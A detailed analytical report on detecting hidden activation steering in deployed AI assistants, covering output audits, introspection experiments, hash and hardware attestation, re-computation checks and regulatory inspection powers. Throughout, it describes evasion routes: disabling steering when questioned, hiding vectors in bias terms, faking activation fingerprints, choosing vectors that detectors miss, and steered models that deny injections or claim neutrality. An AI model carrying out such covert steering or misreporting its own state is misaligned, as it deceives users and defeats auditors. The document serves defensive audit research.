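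To detect a slight commercial tilt, the auditor has to compare large numbers of answers. A better judge wouldn't help much, because the model would have made most of its recommendations of brand A anyway, and the extra ones may look identical.

Statistical audits of whole assistants have a base-rate problem too. If a regulator tests a thousand assistants, one of which is tilted, a 5 percent false alarm rate will produce about 50 false accusations. The regulator can reduce false accusations by repeating the audit with fresh answers for every assistant that fails. With the error rates of the imaginary detector, the share of failing assistants that are actually tilted rises from about 2 percent after one round to 27 percent after two and 87 percent after three. Repeating the audit removes only errors due to chance, so an assistant that fails because of a harmless update, or because its model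 always tended to recommend brand A, will fail every time.

### Finding a tilt without finding its cause

Suppose the consumer group has established beyond reasonable doubt that the assistant recommends brand A 36 percent of the time. Camargo proves that this can't, by itself, reveal how the company produced the tilt. Take a model that gives each possible next word w the probability P(w), and any other distribution Q(w) that uses only words the model could already have chosen. The host can add the following amount to the score of each word:

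s(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w))

The softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding s(w) multiplies each probability by Q(w) / P(w), which changes P(w) to exactly Q(w). In the laptop example, the host multiplies brand A's probability by 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2, raising it to 36 percent. It multiplies the combined probability of the other brands by 0.64 / 0.70, or about 0.91, lowering it to 64 percent.

Another company's model could have learned those probabilities in training and run without any intervention. The two systems' outputs would have the same distribution, so collecting more answers wouldn't distinguish them. The host can choose new values of s(w) at every step, so the argument covers whole answers as well as single words.

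Camargo describes the proof as deliberately simple, and it nearly restates what it means to observe only outputs. It assumes that the second model exists without showing how to train it. In practice, a trained model would never match Q perfectly, but an auditor with a few thousand answers couldn't detect a small mismatch.

The proof covers only changes to word probabilities. Camargo extends the conclusion to activation steering, hidden prompts and retrieved documents by analogy. The analogy is reasonable but imperfect, because a host can't produce every distribution it might want with a steering vector. One fixed vector affects every conversation through the model's upper layers and tends to cause unintended changes, as Adarsh and colleagues found when they measured steered text. Those side effects might form a pattern more typical of steering than of prompting. No one seems to have shown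 that an outsider can recognise this pattern, and a host could try to remove it with corrective vectors.

A trusted reference model weakens the result considerably, as Camargo acknowledges. Suppose the assistant runs an open-weight model, and the consumer group's own copy recommends brand A 30 percent of the time on the same prompts. The developer's published weights then can't explain the extra six points by themselves. Someone must have changed the system after their release, perhaps by adding a steering vector, a hidden prompt or a product catalogue, or by training the model further. This points towards the host or operator rather than the developer. That may be enough for a regulator to open a case under consumer law, which applies to misleading recommendations regardless of the method behind them.

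The host could reply that the shift was an accident, caused by compressing the model or by a different temperature setting. The group can check this by running its own copy with a range of ordinary settings, much as Mei and colleagues do to calibrate their test. If none of them moves brand A by close to six points, that explanation becomes much less plausible. If the tilt vanishes on the day a journalist asks about it and returns a week later, it is more likely to come from a prompt or a vector than from full retraining, though a host can also swap small add-ons to the weights quickly.

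With a closed model, the group usually has no such copy, so it can't tell whether a tilt comes from the developer's training or its steering. To find out, the group would need the server's records, or attestation of what the server was running when it produced the answers.

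## Whether steering leaves traces inside the model or can be reported by it

An auditor who had the server's activations and a trusted copy of the weights could measure steering directly. Some models sometimes detect a steering vector, but they also report vectors that aren't there, so a user who asks an assistant whether anyone is steering it learns almost nothing from the answer.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

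Steering and prompting can lead to the same text through different activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, with probability 1 no prompt gives a model exactly the activations that steering gives it.

A model with a limited context window accepts an enormous but finite number of prompts, so those prompts can produce only a finite number of activations at any layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt can reproduce a steered state only if adding the steering vector to one of these points gives exactly another.

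To show that this almost never happens, Mishra and colleagues take two prompts and define a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖h′(Θ) − k(Θ)‖²

Here h′ is the steered activation on the first prompt and k is the ordinary activation on the second, so g is zero only if the two are equal. The proof assumes that the model is built from real-analytic functions, which match their Taylor series near every point. A vector made by subtracting averages is a combination of the same functions, so g is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as sin x is zero only at isolated points. Mishra and colleagues show that g isn't zero everywhere by constructing one set of weights for which it isn't zero. If a developer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that g is zero at those weights is therefore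 0.

The proof uses an earlier result to extend this from random starting weights to trained ones, provided training takes a finite number of steps. Someone could still design a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

The theorem is only about exact equality. Shifting an activation by a billionth would also move it off every point a prompt can reach, so the proof doesn't show that steered activations look unusual. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but real servers round numbers, which could in principle make two activations coincide. Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model compressed to 4 bits per number, but they leave open how close a prompt could come to a steered state.

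Their experiments on three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters give some idea of the distances. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that matches. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but always failed at the first token when the activations were steered. When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead of requiring a match, they mostly recovered the original prompt. Steering had moved the activations away from their original values without bringing them near those of any other prompt. The steering vectors were strong enough to remove refusals or give the model an evil persona. Steering that only slightly biased the model's answers would presumably move the activations less.

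### What an auditor could measure

An auditor who already has the text of a conversation doesn't need to search through prompts. Suppose the auditor has the complete text, including any system prompt, the activations that the server recorded, and a reference model. They can run the same text through the reference and subtract:

d = h(server) − h(reference)

If the host added a vector v with strength α at layer 20, d is close to zero below that layer and is αv at layer 20 for every steered token. Averaging d at layer 20 over a few hundred of these tokens would remove much of the numerical noise between machines and leave αv.

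This comparison could also help the auditor identify the method, which they can't do from the answers alone. If the host had used a system prompt that was missing from the auditor's text, d would vary from token to token and appear from the lowest layers onwards. Retrained weights would usually also make d vary with the text. One exception is a fixed vector that a developer writes permanently into the weights as a constant term, which has exactly the same effect as steering. The developer of a closed model could then supply the altered weights as the reference, and d would be zero.

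An auditor without a reference model can still look for a particular vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, treat the ordinary variation in activations as a bell curve in many dimensions, with a covariance matrix Σ that records how the numbers vary together. How easily someone can detect a known vector v then depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The ratio is higher if the vector is strong or points in a direction along which activations normally vary little. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, an auditor has about a 26 percent chance of detecting the vector from a single token if the ratio is 1, and about a 91 percent chance if it is 3. More tokens provide more evidence, though neighbouring tokens aren't independent. A political vector may be hard to detect, because activations already vary along a partisan direction whenever the text is about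 politics.

After recovering a vector, the auditor would have to work out what it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that might help. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. But the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, and steered activations may be unlike any the tool has learned to describe. The auditor should therefore also add the vector to a copy of the model and see how the answers change.

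The subtraction is reliable only if the recorded activations are the ones the model actually used. A host could record them just before adding the vector, so the auditor would also need some assurance about the server and its code.

### Why the text doesn't reveal it

None of this helps someone who sees only the answers. The softmax gives every token some probability, so in principle an unsteered model could write any answer that a steered one writes. A prompt can also produce much the same behaviour as a steering vector without producing the same activations.

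Mishra and colleagues show this with 572 harmful requests. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 16 percent of them normally and 98 percent when steered. Forcing its answer to begin with "Here" instead raised compliance to 96 percent. They scored the answers by searching for set phrases, which is crude, but the effects were clearly similar. In another test, prompts containing 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers also overcame refusals, but the activations moved further from the steered ones.

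Steering can succeed where a particular prompt fails. One model with extra safety training resisted the "Here" trick every time but complied with 91 percent of the requests when steered. A different prompt might also have worked, and a reader would still see only the answer, which could have had some other cause.

Even someone who knew that a host was steering a model couldn't identify the steering vector from the model's answers. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), large families of different interventions have indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

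### Injecting a concept and asking the model

The other source of internal evidence is the model's reports about itself. The standard test is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025 (*New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). The experimenter makes a steering vector for a concept such as bread and tells the model that researchers can plant "thoughts" in it but will do so in only some trials. The experimenter then adds the vector or, in control trials, leaves the model unchanged, and asks the model whether it notices anything.

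To succeed, the model has to report an injection first and then name the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a later re-examination of the experiment. There were no false alarms in 100 control trials. Lindsey (2026) calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" in the full paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

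Hidden steering would probably be harder for a model to notice than the steering in the experiment. There, the model was told what to look for, and the vectors represented concepts with obvious names, unlike a slight preference for one party's framing.

The prompt also greatly affects how often a model reports steering. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported only 0.3 percent of the injections. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the model reported nearly 40 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. They also converted activations from the intermediate layers into provisional word scores and found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. A model can therefore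 deny an injection even though its activations contain evidence of one.

### Training a model to notice

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to strengthen this ability by fine-tuning seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models with vectors for 500 concepts and mixed in examples with random noise, with no injection, or with a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, detection rates ranged from 43.3 percent for Llama 3 8B to 95.5 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B, which had detected only 7.9 percent before the training. The best model also named the concept in 71.2 percent of trials. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

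These detectors have weaknesses that a careful host could exploit. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56 percent at 1 and 94 percent at 2. Its detection rate also depended on how the researchers had made the vector. It detected 91 percent of vectors from one kind of trained probe, which point in nearly the same direction as vectors made by subtraction. But it detected only 1 percent of those from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. A host with access to the detector could try several vectors and keep one that it failed to detect.

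Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. The researchers asked five of them factual questions while steering each one towards a particular wrong answer. In all five, steering succeeded more often after the detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The largest increase was in Gemma, from 14 to 40 percent. Steering succeeded more often partly because strong steering had often made the original models produce gibberish, which counted as a failure, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the chosen wrong answer.

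The training also lowered Gemma's score on a mathematics benchmark from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Qwen 2.5 32B went from complying with 1 percent of harmful requests to 23 percent, without any steering. Better training methods might avoid some of this damage, but they wouldn't stop the host of an open-weight model from serving the original version, which wasn't trained to detect steering.

### What the models are detecting

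A model that reports an injection may only be reacting to something odd. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model could have scored just as well by detecting that something was strange as by detecting the vector. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated these two possibilities by adding a third condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and nothing was injected.

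Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both reproduced Claude's pattern of occasional detections and very few false alarms. But they also reported injections when given the "obsessed" prompts, where only the text was unusual and their activations had not been tampered with. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

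A user wouldn't care whether a detector relied on true introspection if it worked. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that printed a warning whenever activations grew too large could detect interventions without any self-knowledge. But a detector that also reacts to strange prompts will raise false alarms for people with unusual requests, and it can't tell an operator's odd system prompt from a host's steering vector.

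Other replications have produced conflicting results. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open-weight models and traced changes in their yes-or-no answers to how confident the models were before the injection. A vector might turn a low-confidence "no" into a "yes" simply by disturbing the model. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect in a much larger model across various layers and injection strengths.

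In the review *LLM Introspection*, published on December 4, 2026, Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, though a definitive answer is not yet possible. The most plausible exceptions are closed models that only their developers can test, so Shiller thinks those developers need to show that their models are different. The fine-tuning results show that a model can learn to report some vectors accurately, but not that an ordinary assistant can do so without that training.

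### When self-reports and behaviour separate

Steering could also make an assistant's self-description wrong by changing its behaviour but not how it describes itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open-weight models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model either answered a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task.

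Vectors built from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed behaviour in none. Vectors built from the model's own decisions changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons, while the questionnaire answers stayed within the range that random vectors produce. The researchers then combined one vector of each kind, reversing the sign of the one that affected questionnaire answers. In 69 to 89 percent of these combinations, depending on the model, the model's description of its willingness to take risks moved in the opposite direction to its behaviour.

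A host might similarly combine a vector that favours brand A with one that makes the assistant describe itself as impartial. The study covered only risk-taking, so it doesn't establish that this would work for brands or politics. Still, its results mean an assistant's claim to be neutral is poor evidence of how it behaves.

### Asking an assistant whether someone is steering it

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an assistant's host is steering it, and asks the assistant. If Lindsey's figures applied, a steered assistant would say "no" 80 percent of the time and an unsteered one would always say "no". After hearing "no", the user should lower the probability of steering to:

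0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44 percent

That is a small change, and it assumes favourable conditions. At the 0.3 percent detection rate that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found before improving the prompt, the probability would fall only to 49.9 percent.

False alarms were rare in Lindsey's controls, which used calm, standardised prompts. A "yes" would be strong evidence if false alarms were as rare in other conversations. But a user's insistence that the assistant is hiding something is an unusual prompt about steering, and might be enough to produce a false confession. Claude's admissions in the November 2026 sabotage accusations were similarly weak evidence.

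Developers also train models in what to say about themselves. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Keeling, 2026) reports that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, and that steering can reverse this. A model that has learned to deny having internal states may therefore deny an injection, regardless of what its activations contain. If a vector can change what a model says about its own mind, a host could try using one to stop the model from reporting that it is being steered.

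Assistants are often unaware of much simpler facts about themselves than whether they are being steered. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they were. They got their model family right but didn't know their version or tier. In an ordinary chat, the system prompt supplies this information. A host could disclose its steering there too, but the user would then be relying on the host's disclosure rather than the model's introspection.

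*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) proposes a stricter test of self-reports. A report counts as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, models could appear to know their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, while failing this test. A user can apply the same idea by asking an assistant whether it is being steered, then giving the transcript to a different assistant and asking whether the answers look steered. If both give the same reply for the same reasons, the first assistant probably based its reply on the text rather than on special access to its activations.

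The host that steers the model also controls the conditions under which it answers. The host could set α to zero whenever a message mentions steering, so the vector would be absent when the model answers "no". The earlier answers would still be in the conversation, but the host could have the model process them again without the vector, so that only their text could still reflect the steering. Even a model with perfect introspection would then have no injection to report. A less careful host could add an instruction to deny steering, or lower the probability of the word "yes".

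Asking a model whether it is being steered is more informative when an independent auditor controls the model and can prevent these tricks. But an auditor with that much access can also inspect the intermediate layers, where signs of an injection may be clear even when the model's answer is no. The auditor can also compare the activations with those of a reference model, which doesn't depend on the model's answer.

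## Inspecting and verifying the inference configuration

An auditor with access to a host's servers can look for steering directly, because a host that steers a model has to store the vector and run code that applies it. Showing that the host still uses the inspected configuration to serve users the next day is harder. Trusted hardware and re-running sampled requests can both help, though nobody appears to have tested either on a steering vector. European regulators already have legal powers to look inside the largest assistants. Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but those auditors have a different job.

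### What an auditor would inspect

The auditor first checks the weights by computing a hash of the weight files, a short string that changes if even one bit of a file changes, and comparing it with the hash of a reference copy. For an open-weight model, the reference is the version the developer published. For a closed model, it could be the copy that outside evaluators tested before release, provided someone recorded its hash at the time. If the host compresses the weights, the hashes will differ even if nobody has tampered with them, so the auditor has to compress the reference in the same way before comparing.

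An auditor who searched only for stored vectors would miss a simple trick. In many models, a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, called a bias term. Steering the layer's output gives:

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The host can replace a bias term b with b + αv, delete the steering vector v and the code that applied it, and get the same answers. Some models, including the Llama family, have no bias terms, so a new one would stand out. In those models, the host could instead add αv to every row of the token embedding table, which steers the model before its first layer. The hash comparison exposes both changes. A vector stored in either place affects every conversation, so a host that wants to steer only some users still needs a way to switch the effect on and off.

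The auditor searches the serving code for any place where the program can change a layer's output, including plug-ins and custom code of the kind that vLLM and SGLang accept. The auditor should also build the program from its source and compare the result with what is installed, because the installed copy can contain steering code that the source doesn't. The auditor should also check which settings a request can carry. If a request can carry a steering vector, as with one of the vLLM plug-ins, the server might store no vector and receive one from another machine with each request.

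For each vector, the auditor needs the texts that engineers used to make it, and the layer and strengths in use. The auditor can then test the vector on political and commercial prompts in a copy of the model, at every strength the host uses, because Hewitt's result means findings at one strength may not hold at another.

An auditor may learn more from the rules that decide when a vector applies than from the vector itself. For example, a vector that makes answers warmer is unremarkable unless the host applies it only to users who are about to pay. The rule could depend on a classifier, a field in the user's account or an experiment that sorts users into groups. The auditor can run recorded traffic through the rules to count how often each vector applies and see which users it affects.

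Prompts are easy to read, but several systems may add to them, so the auditor needs the full text the model received, not just a template. The sampling settings include the temperature and any table of adjustments to word probabilities, where a boosted brand name would be easy to spot. An adjustment may be a watermark, so it isn't suspicious in itself.

Finally, the change logs cover the period before the auditor arrived. The auditor can compare the dates of changes with complaints, elections, advertising contracts and earlier evaluations. If a host removed a vector the day before each evaluation and restored it the day after, the logs would be the best evidence of this, unless the host could edit them.

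### Signing the configuration

An inspection describes a server at one moment, and a host can change α a minute later. Camargo proposes that the host publish a signed record of its configuration:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is a hash function, θ is the weights, I is the inference policy (including vectors, strengths and filters), S is the sampling configuration, C is the serving code, t is the time and K is the signing key. During the inspection, the auditor hashes each component and checks that the results match the record. If the host later raises α from 1 to 1.1, H(I) changes completely, so outsiders can see that the policy changed without learning what it contains.

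A fuller version, which Camargo calls a deployment manifest, has separate hashes for the system prompt, the retrieval system and the activation interventions. This would help an auditor ignore routine prompt changes and concentrate on a new vector. A hash alone doesn't hide a short setting such as α, because anyone can hash a few thousand likely values and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number before hashing and show it only to the auditor.

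The record also has to cover anything that varies between requests. If the server calculates α from a user's profile, H(I) covers the formula but not the result, so a user with α = 0 and a user with α = 2 would have the same record. The host could also log and sign the value it used for each answer. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a comparable system for billing, in which a receipt ties the approved deployment, the computation and the charge to the same request.

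Old records also need protection. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting an entry breaks every later link. The host could still keep two logs and show them to different auditors. Regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere the host can't change it would prevent that.

### Trusted hardware

A company can sign a false record with its own key, so attestation has the hardware produce the signature instead. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which isolate code and data from the rest of a machine and can prove remotely that they are running specific, unmodified code. Typically, the processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed message includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so the host can't reuse an old proof.

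*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to verify a model whose weights are secret. The server's code is open source, and the hardware attests that this exact code is running. The code hashes the weights and adds the hash to the attestation evidence. Separately, an automated auditor on trusted hardware tests the weights and issues a certificate for that hash. A verifier can then link the running server to the test results without seeing the weights. In the paper's example, the certificate contains a score for resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads), but it could also contain a score for political slant.

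A certificate that covers only the weights doesn't show whether steering is on if the server loads the steering vector from a file it doesn't hash or accepts one with a request. To guard against this, a verifier can read the open-source code and require a version that either hashes every vector or can't load one.

The host could also run one attested server for auditors and send the public to another. To prevent this, the attested machine can create an encryption key and include it in the signed evidence, so that only that machine can read what the user sends. The user's software has to check the evidence each time it connects. When the user connects to the host through an operator, the operator may be the only party able to check it.

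The hardware has weaknesses too, and the host is unusually well placed to exploit them because it owns the machines. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers. Someone with such a key can sign false evidence. Attestation therefore protects better against a careless employee of the host than against a host willing to tamper with its own hardware.

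*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a design that doesn't need a trusted graphics processor. An ordinary one does the heavy computation for a model's attention blocks, and a small trusted environment checks each result before using it. The check should catch a vector secretly added to one of those results. The rest of each layer would need its own protection.

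### Re-running requests on a reference system

An auditor who has the weights can also take a sample of real answers and repeat the computation. The results rarely match exactly, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Researchers have therefore developed checks that tolerate small numerical differences.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host save a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. After every 32 new tokens, the host takes the 128 largest values in the final layer and encodes them and their positions in 258 bytes. To check an answer, the verifier runs the whole text through the reference model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the largest values with the saved ones. Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and finer digits. The check fails if more than 38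 of the 128 exponents don't match, or if the finer digits differ too much.

Across different processors and software, honest runs produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. In a dishonest test directly relevant to hidden commercial influence, Ong and colleagues added a system prompt that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever someone asked about health, then checked the answers without that prompt. They found at least 95 mismatches every time. A prompt to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty produced at least 74 mismatches, and a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method also caught every substituted model, with no false alarms.

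In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed two more sensitive checks. Activation-DiFR compresses the activations by projecting them onto a few random directions, which roughly preserves the distances between them. With only two tokens, it distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per number from the original almost perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues note that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect such minor changes.

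Neither paper appears to report a test with a steering vector. Both methods compare activations, so in principle they can detect altered activations as well as swapped or compressed models. A strong vector added at a middle layer would probably change the final layer's activations enough for TOPLOC to detect. A weak one might not, because TOPLOC allows 38 mismatches. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to prompts or weights are much harder to detect. Activation-DiFR would have a better chance of detecting a weak vector, especially if the host took the fingerprint at the steered layer, where the two activations differ by αv.

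A dishonest host could still defeat both methods by writing the answer with steering on, running the finished text through the clean model, and submitting the clean model's fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such fingerprints show only that the activations fit the text, not that the model wrote it. They argue that a host using a cheaper model would gain little from this trick, since it would have to run the expensive model anyway. That argument doesn't apply to a host that wants to promote a party or a sponsor. Such a host isn't trying to save computing power, and hiding the vector would take only one extra pass over each answer.

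### Checking the words with a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the other method in the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of words, so the extra pass doesn't help the host. Most serving software draws each token by adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the w with the highest z(w) + T × g(w)

Here z(w) is the model's score for token w, T is the temperature and g(w) is the noise. A number called the seed determines all the noise, so a verifier using the same seed as the host can predict almost exactly which tokens an honest host would choose. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. When a token differs, the method measures how far its total falls below the expected token's total, and averages these gaps over many tokens.

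In the laptop example, steering raised brand A from 30 to 36 percent of top recommendations. Suppose the vector has an effect only when the assistant names a laptop. In about 6 answers out of 100, the assistant would then name brand A where the reference, run with the same seed, would name B or C. Numerical noise also causes mismatches, but these should be rarer and shouldn't all favour the same brand. The auditor could also identify the individual answers that the vector changed, which is impossible if nobody recorded the seed.

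The auditor would have to look specifically at brand names, because an average over all the tokens would hide the changes among ordinary mismatches. If steering can affect one token in a 500-token answer, and changes it 6 percent of the time, only about 1 token in 8,000 changes. The published tests show a similar weakness. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, but smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000. With one model, when the honest runs came from a mixture of processors, the standard version of Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

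| Method | What the verifier checks | What it detected in tests | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Largest values in the final activations | Other models, hidden prompts, lower precision | About 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token |
| Activation-DiFR | Random projections of the activations | 4-bit compression from 2 tokens | Under 0.5 bytes per token on matching hardware |
| Token-DiFR | Chosen tokens, given a shared seed | 4-bit compression from 300 tokens | None, apart from sharing the seed |

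All three methods require the weights. Anyone can use them on an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer has to run the check or give an auditor access. Token-DiFR also works without a shared seed if the verifier asks for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Ordinary users rarely make such requests, so a host could cheat by switching its steering off for them.

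Cryptographic proofs avoid sharing the weights, but they are still far too slow to use on every answer. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model and 18 days to check it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) requires proofs for only a sample of requests, which makes the overhead negligible for a service that answers billions a day.

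Sampling works well when the check can catch a single altered answer. If a host alters a fraction f of its answers, the chance that n randomly chosen answers include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a host steers one answer in a hundred, an auditor who checks 300 answers has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one steered answer. Detecting steering that rare by comparing answers from outside took about 9 million answers from each system. An intervention as rare as Fable 5's hidden safeguard would take about 10,000 checks. At 500 tokens each, that is 5 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating tokens costs a few dollars per million. The host must commit to its fingerprints or proofs before it learns which answers the auditor will choose. The auditor also needs the full text of real users' conversations, so privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

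### What a verified configuration leaves open

Attestation can prove that a particular policy ran but not, as Camargo points out, that the policy was politically neutral, commercially fair or legal. A company could publish flawless records of a server steered to favour a sponsor's laptops in every answer. Someone still has to judge the policy, and an auditor who certifies the records without examining the steering vectors may give users false confidence.

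Auditors can't determine a steering vector's purpose from the several thousand numbers that make it up. Engineers could build a vector that makes a model favour expensive laptops because customers complained about poor quality or because a manufacturer paid them, and the numbers might be identical in both cases. Evidence about purpose has to come from the training texts, internal messages, contracts and the people involved. An auditor's terms should therefore cover interviews and business documents as well as servers.

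Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Weights are valuable, and giving an auditor a copy creates another opportunity for theft. A vector that controls refusals could help someone remove them, and knowing a safeguard's exact rules would help people evade it. Having auditors work on the company's premises reduces these risks but makes the auditors dependent on what the company chooses to show them.

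In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private code inside trusted hardware and answers an outsider's questions about it. The outsider could ask whether any part of the code modifies activations, and would receive a signed transcript but not the code. The company might plant comments in the code that instruct the auditor to give a favourable answer, but it would have to do so before the audit starts, since the transcript begins with a hash of the files. The planted text would also appear in the transcript. The answers are still a language model's opinion of the code, and the model may overlook a well-disguised vector.

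### European inspection powers

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

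The wording refers to access to the model, so a company might argue that a steering vector in its serving system isn't part of the model. The Commission could reply, with good reason, that "harmful manipulation" is one of the four systemic risks named in the EU's code of practice for these models, and that nobody can assess that risk in a deployed assistant without knowing how the company alters the assistant's answers. A slight preference for one laptop would be much harder to present as a systemic risk.

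National authorities can use the EU's general market surveillance powers to investigate suspected violations of Article 5. These powers include demanding technical documents, making unannounced inspections and, where necessary, obtaining access to software. They also apply to a host or operator that didn't develop the model. The difficulty is getting an authority to suspect steering and finding inspectors who know where to look.

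The Digital Services Act provides the most suitable powers, but only over very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission can inspect these companies' premises, order access to their databases and algorithms, and require explanations of how these work. These powers apply whether a company changes its model's answers through weights, prompts or activations. The companies must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises.

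The additional duties normally begin four months after the Commission notifies a service of its designation. ChatGPT was designated in August, so its first annual audit hasn't happened yet. That audit will have to cover the company's assessment of risks to elections and civic discourse. An auditor could reasonably ask for a list of every steering vector and rule that affects political answers, but the law doesn't require such a list. If the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function, the audit might not cover steering in other conversations.

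### The auditors that American companies agreed to hire

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can compel a company to hand over documents when it investigates deception, and courts can order disclosure in lawsuits, but neither power amounts to routine inspection. The nearest thing to routine inspection is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. The companies committed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

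According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an external auditor assesses whether those controls work. The named risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems in unintended ways. The published remit doesn't mention steering, persuasion, advertising or political neutrality.

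"Alignment" during "deployment" is broad enough for an auditor to ask about runtime interventions. A hidden safeguard like the one in Fable 5 would be a natural thing to ask about, because it was a control on a dangerous capability. But alignment controls are mainly meant to catch behavior the developer doesn't want, and the company intends a paid brand preference. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control works without ever seeing the vector that steers the model towards the sponsor.

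The accord is also a weak means of getting access. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the question is fair when each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

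The accord also does not cover every company that could steer a model. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services run models for many other businesses, are not among the six. Neither are the smaller hosts of open-weight models, whose customers may know the least about what happens to the activations.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the best source of evidence about a vector's purpose. An employee might know that "tone adjustment 3" began as a request from the advertising team, a fact that no hash or activation would show. Hidden commercial steering would probably involve engineers who made and tested the vector, someone who negotiated the payment and someone who reported the results to the client. But a political tilt ordered by an owner could involve only one or two people with access to the serving system.

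An auditor faced with thousands of configuration changes might never examine the right one, but an employee could point to a date or a file. A tamper-evident log would then let the auditor check the claim without the employee copying confidential material. Checking the claim also protects the company, because an employee might mistake a harmless experiment for a political steering vector.

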